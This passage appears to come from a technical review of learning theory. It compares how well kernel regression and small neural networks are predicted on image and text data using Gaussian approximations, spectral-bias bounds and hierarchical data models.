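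Each kernel has a set of eigenfunctions that are orthonormal under D, each with an eigenvalue λ. The number of examples a learner needs to learn an eigenfunction is roughly proportional to 1/λ. Earlier work gives formulas for computing test error from the eigenvalues and the target's coefficient on each eigenfunction. Finding the eigenfunctions is the hard part when the distribution is as complicated as that of photographs.

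Karkada and colleagues propose using the eigenfunctions that would be correct if the inputs were Gaussian. They rotate the data to its principal directions, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, then rescale each coordinate to variance 1. Their eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the resulting coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on. To get the eigenvalue of a product, they raise each direction's original variance to the degree of its Hermite polynomial, then multiply these powers together and by a constant that depends on the kernel and the product's total degree.

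For example, suppose a Gaussian kernel is wide compared with the data, and the data's variances along the first two directions are 0.1 and 0.01 times the squared width.

| Pattern in the labels | Degree | Eigenvalue, up to a common factor |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.01 |
| z₁² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.001 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 3 | 0.001 |

A quadratic pattern along the high-variance direction is as easy to learn as a linear pattern along the low-variance one. With a standard Gaussian, all directions have equal variance, and every linear pattern is learned before every quadratic one. So the covariance of the data changes which targets are easy to learn.

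Karkada and colleagues prove that the proposal is correct for Gaussian inputs in the limit of wide kernels. For real data they treat it as a hypothesis, which they test by comparing predicted and measured learning curves on ImageNet photographs, street-view house numbers (SVHN), and CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Their plots show close agreement for polynomial targets and for real class labels reduced to two values. On ImageNet they also predict how many examples the learner needs to reach a squared error of 0.5 on polynomial targets, including the constant factor that scaling laws usually leave out.

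The prediction requires labelled data as well as the covariance, because it depends on the target's coefficients. Estimating them by averaging the label times each Hermite polynomial would give values that are too large, since the polynomials are not quite orthogonal on real images. The low-degree algorithm overestimated coefficients for the same reason when x₂ was a copy of x₁. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by subtracting from each polynomial the part that the previous ones explain.

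The agreement depends on three conditions:

- The kernel must be wide enough that each degree has much smaller eigenvalues than the one below it.
- For some kernels, the inputs must all have about the same length. This happens when the variance is spread over many directions. With 900 equal directions, the squared length of a Gaussian input typically varies by about 5 per cent. If one direction has variance 100 and the other 900 have 0.1 each, it varies by about 75 per cent.
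- The data must be "Gaussian enough", for instance in the distribution of individual coordinates.

Complicated datasets are more likely to satisfy the third condition. The agreement worsened from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst on tables of ordinary measurements. A single column in a table may take only a few values, whereas a principal coordinate of a photograph adds up contributions from thousands of pixels.

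Karkada and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the usual universality assumption, but their prediction uses both. Their proposal treats the inputs as Gaussian to find the kernel's eigenfunctions. The universality assumption, used in the formulas for the test error, treats the kernel's features as Gaussian. This is false even for Gaussian inputs, because z² − 1 is not Gaussian when z is.

They also trained three-layer networks on the polynomial targets, with weights that changed substantially during training. On both Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-5m, the networks learned the polynomials in order of their eigenvalues, largest first. Training time grew like 1/√λ, whereas the number of examples needed in kernel regression grows like 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took the network about ten times as long to learn.

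### A trained network on handwritten digits

Kernel regression uses fixed features, but much of the interest in neural networks comes from the way training adapts their features to the task. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates the lowest error that any learner could reach when the target is a random network. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d², so there are about as many examples as weights. The paper presents the calculation as a theory that experiments support, not as a full proof.

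For the test on real inputs, they shrank MNIST digits to 12 by 12 pixels, so d = 144. They replaced the digit labels with noisy labels from a random network with one hidden layer of 72 tanh units. They then sampled from the Bayesian posterior over the hidden weights and compared the error with the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance.

The theory's predictions matched the results on real data except when examples were scarce. Barbier and colleagues suggest that a few very large eigenvalues of the covariance matrix explain the gap. Their theory uses only the overall distribution of the eigenvalues, in which a handful of outliers has vanishing weight as the dimension d grows. At d = 144, a handful can still matter. If three eigenvalues were 24 and the other 141 were about 0.51, half of the variance would lie in 2 per cent of the directions, and a learner with few examples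 would learn mostly about those directions.

The theory also covers deeper networks, but this test used a single hidden layer. For correlated inputs, the theory requires an activation whose second Hermite coefficient is zero, such as tanh. This excludes ReLU, which is more common in practice. Ordinary training may also fail to reach the lowest possible error. On Gaussian inputs, when all the target's output weights were equal, the standard optimiser Adam soon stalled at a higher error, and the number of steps it took to improve grew exponentially with d.

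### Data that make a hard function look easy

A learner can have a low test error on real data without having learned the target. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, use the parity of all d bits as an example. Suppose d is even and every bit in the data is a copy of the first. The parity is then always 1, so a learner that has only learned to output the constant 1 makes no errors.

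Partial copying has a milder effect. If x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, the parity of six bits reduces to x₅x₆. The less varied the inputs are, the more functions agree on them, and a learner can succeed by finding the simplest of these. Similarly, the majority of three bits reduced to x₁ when x₂ was a copy of x₁.

Spectral bias is the tendency of a learner to pick up functions with large eigenvalues first. Lavie and Ringel separate the part that belongs to the kernel from the part that the data contribute. They train on the real dataset but judge the result under an idealised distribution q, for which symmetry makes the eigenfunctions easy to find. For an eigenfunction φ under q, a target y and a learned function f̂, they define

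L = E_q[φ(x)f̂(x)] / E_q[φ(x)y(x)].

L is 1 if the learner has fully recovered that component of the target. In the parity example with copied bits, L is 0 when f̂ = 1 and q is uniform over all bit strings.

They prove that the number of examples needed to reach L = 1 − ε is at least

σ²(1 − ε)/λ × |E_q[φy]| / √(E_S[φ²] E_S[y²]),

where λ is the eigenvalue under q, σ² is the strength of the ridge penalty, and E_S is the average over the training sample. The sample enters only through the average sizes of φ and y, so nobody has to find the eigenfunctions for the real data. For the parity of all bits, judged on a sphere, the bound grows exponentially with d whatever training distribution on the bits someone chooses. This concerns fixed kernels, so it does not contradict the success of networks that train first on biased bits and then on uniform ones.

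Lavie and Ringel tested the bound on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, reduced to 18 principal directions and scaled to lie on a sphere. They expected the kernel to learn linear targets first, then quadratic ones, then those of degree four, because of the sphere's symmetry. All patterns of one degree have the same eigenvalue on the sphere, and the eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, which is 1 for a normalised kernel. In 18 dimensions there are 18 independent linear patterns, 170 quadratic ones and 5,814 of degree four, so their eigenvalues can be at most 1/18, 1/170 and 1/5,814. The kernel learned random targets in the expected order on all three datasets, and in most cases the bound indicated roughly where learning began.

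Lavie and Ringel offer less evidence on language models. They consider a transformer in the kernel limit that must copy the previous token (a word or word fragment), an ability that many forms of in-context learning use. With a context of L tokens and a vocabulary of V, the bound is about σ²LV examples, even on natural text. For L = 8,192 and V = 65,536, the product LV is about 5 × 10⁸. They compare this with Olsson and colleagues' observation that a related ability appears after about 10⁹ tokens of training.

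Each example in the bound is a whole sequence, so the similarity of the two numbers means little. In tokens, the bound is about 4 × 10¹² times σ², and σ² is unclear for a real model. If σ² were near 1, the real models would have learned thousands of times faster than the kernel limit allows.

### Values, exponents and mechanisms

A theory can predict the error itself, the rate at which the error falls, or only the order in which a learner picks up patterns. Suppose the error is C/n^(1/3), where n is the number of training examples. A theory with the right exponent but a constant C that is ten times too small would underestimate the number of examples needed by a factor of 1,000. A correct exponent alone is therefore little help in deciding how much data to collect.

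| What the theory predicts | Kernel and linear methods | Networks with a few layers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error itself | Correct on several image datasets, under the conditions above | Correct for MNIST inputs with labels from a random network, except when examples are scarce | No prediction from these theories |
| A scaling exponent | Examples needed grow like 1/λ, on ImageNet with polynomial targets | Training time grows like 1/√λ, on generated images | Correct for transformers on artificial hierarchical sequences |
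| A mechanism | Patterns with large eigenvalues come first | The same order | Long contexts and large vocabularies make copying slow to learn, in the kernel limit |

The scaling result for language models is the one by Cagnetta and colleagues.

The argument from many weak features also applies less directly to text. A transformer usually receives each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1. If a word makes up one token in 10,000, its coordinate, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has a fourth moment of about 10,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Sums over many positions or many words may be closer to Gaussian, but a model often has to respond to one particular word.

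### Models of natural data

Karkada and colleagues argue that no formula will ever describe a real dataset completely. They suggest looking for a description that is much simpler than the data but sufficient to predict how well a given type of learner will do. For kernel regression on images, the covariance and the target's Hermite coefficients seem to be enough. They regard this as a proof of concept and say that similar theories for more general algorithms may be a good end goal for learning theory.

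A Gaussian description of the data may be too simple to predict how a learner that builds its own features will perform. In a small hierarchical example, a label of +1 or −1 is the product of two hidden symbols, each of which is the product of two visible bits, and all consistent combinations are equally likely. The label is then the parity of four uniform bits. Within each class, each bit has mean 0 and no two bits are correlated, so the two classes have the same mean and covariance. Replacing each class with a Gaussian that has this mean and covariance removes all information about the label from the inputs.

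Given enough examples, a linear function fitted by least squares predicts 0 for every input and has a squared error of 1, both before and after the replacement, so universality holds for it. A learner that memorises the 16 possible inputs makes no errors on the original data but can only guess on the Gaussian version. The replacement removes higher-order structure, so universality fails only for learners that can use that structure.

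The hierarchical model of Cagnetta and colleagues is a larger version of this idea. It keeps dependencies that a Gaussian with the same covariance would lose, but is simple enough to yield formulas for learning curves. However, the analyst chooses the rules of the hierarchy, which can't be estimated directly from a dataset as a covariance matrix can. To predict a learning curve for real text in the same way, someone would first have to infer the rules, or their relevant statistics, from the text.
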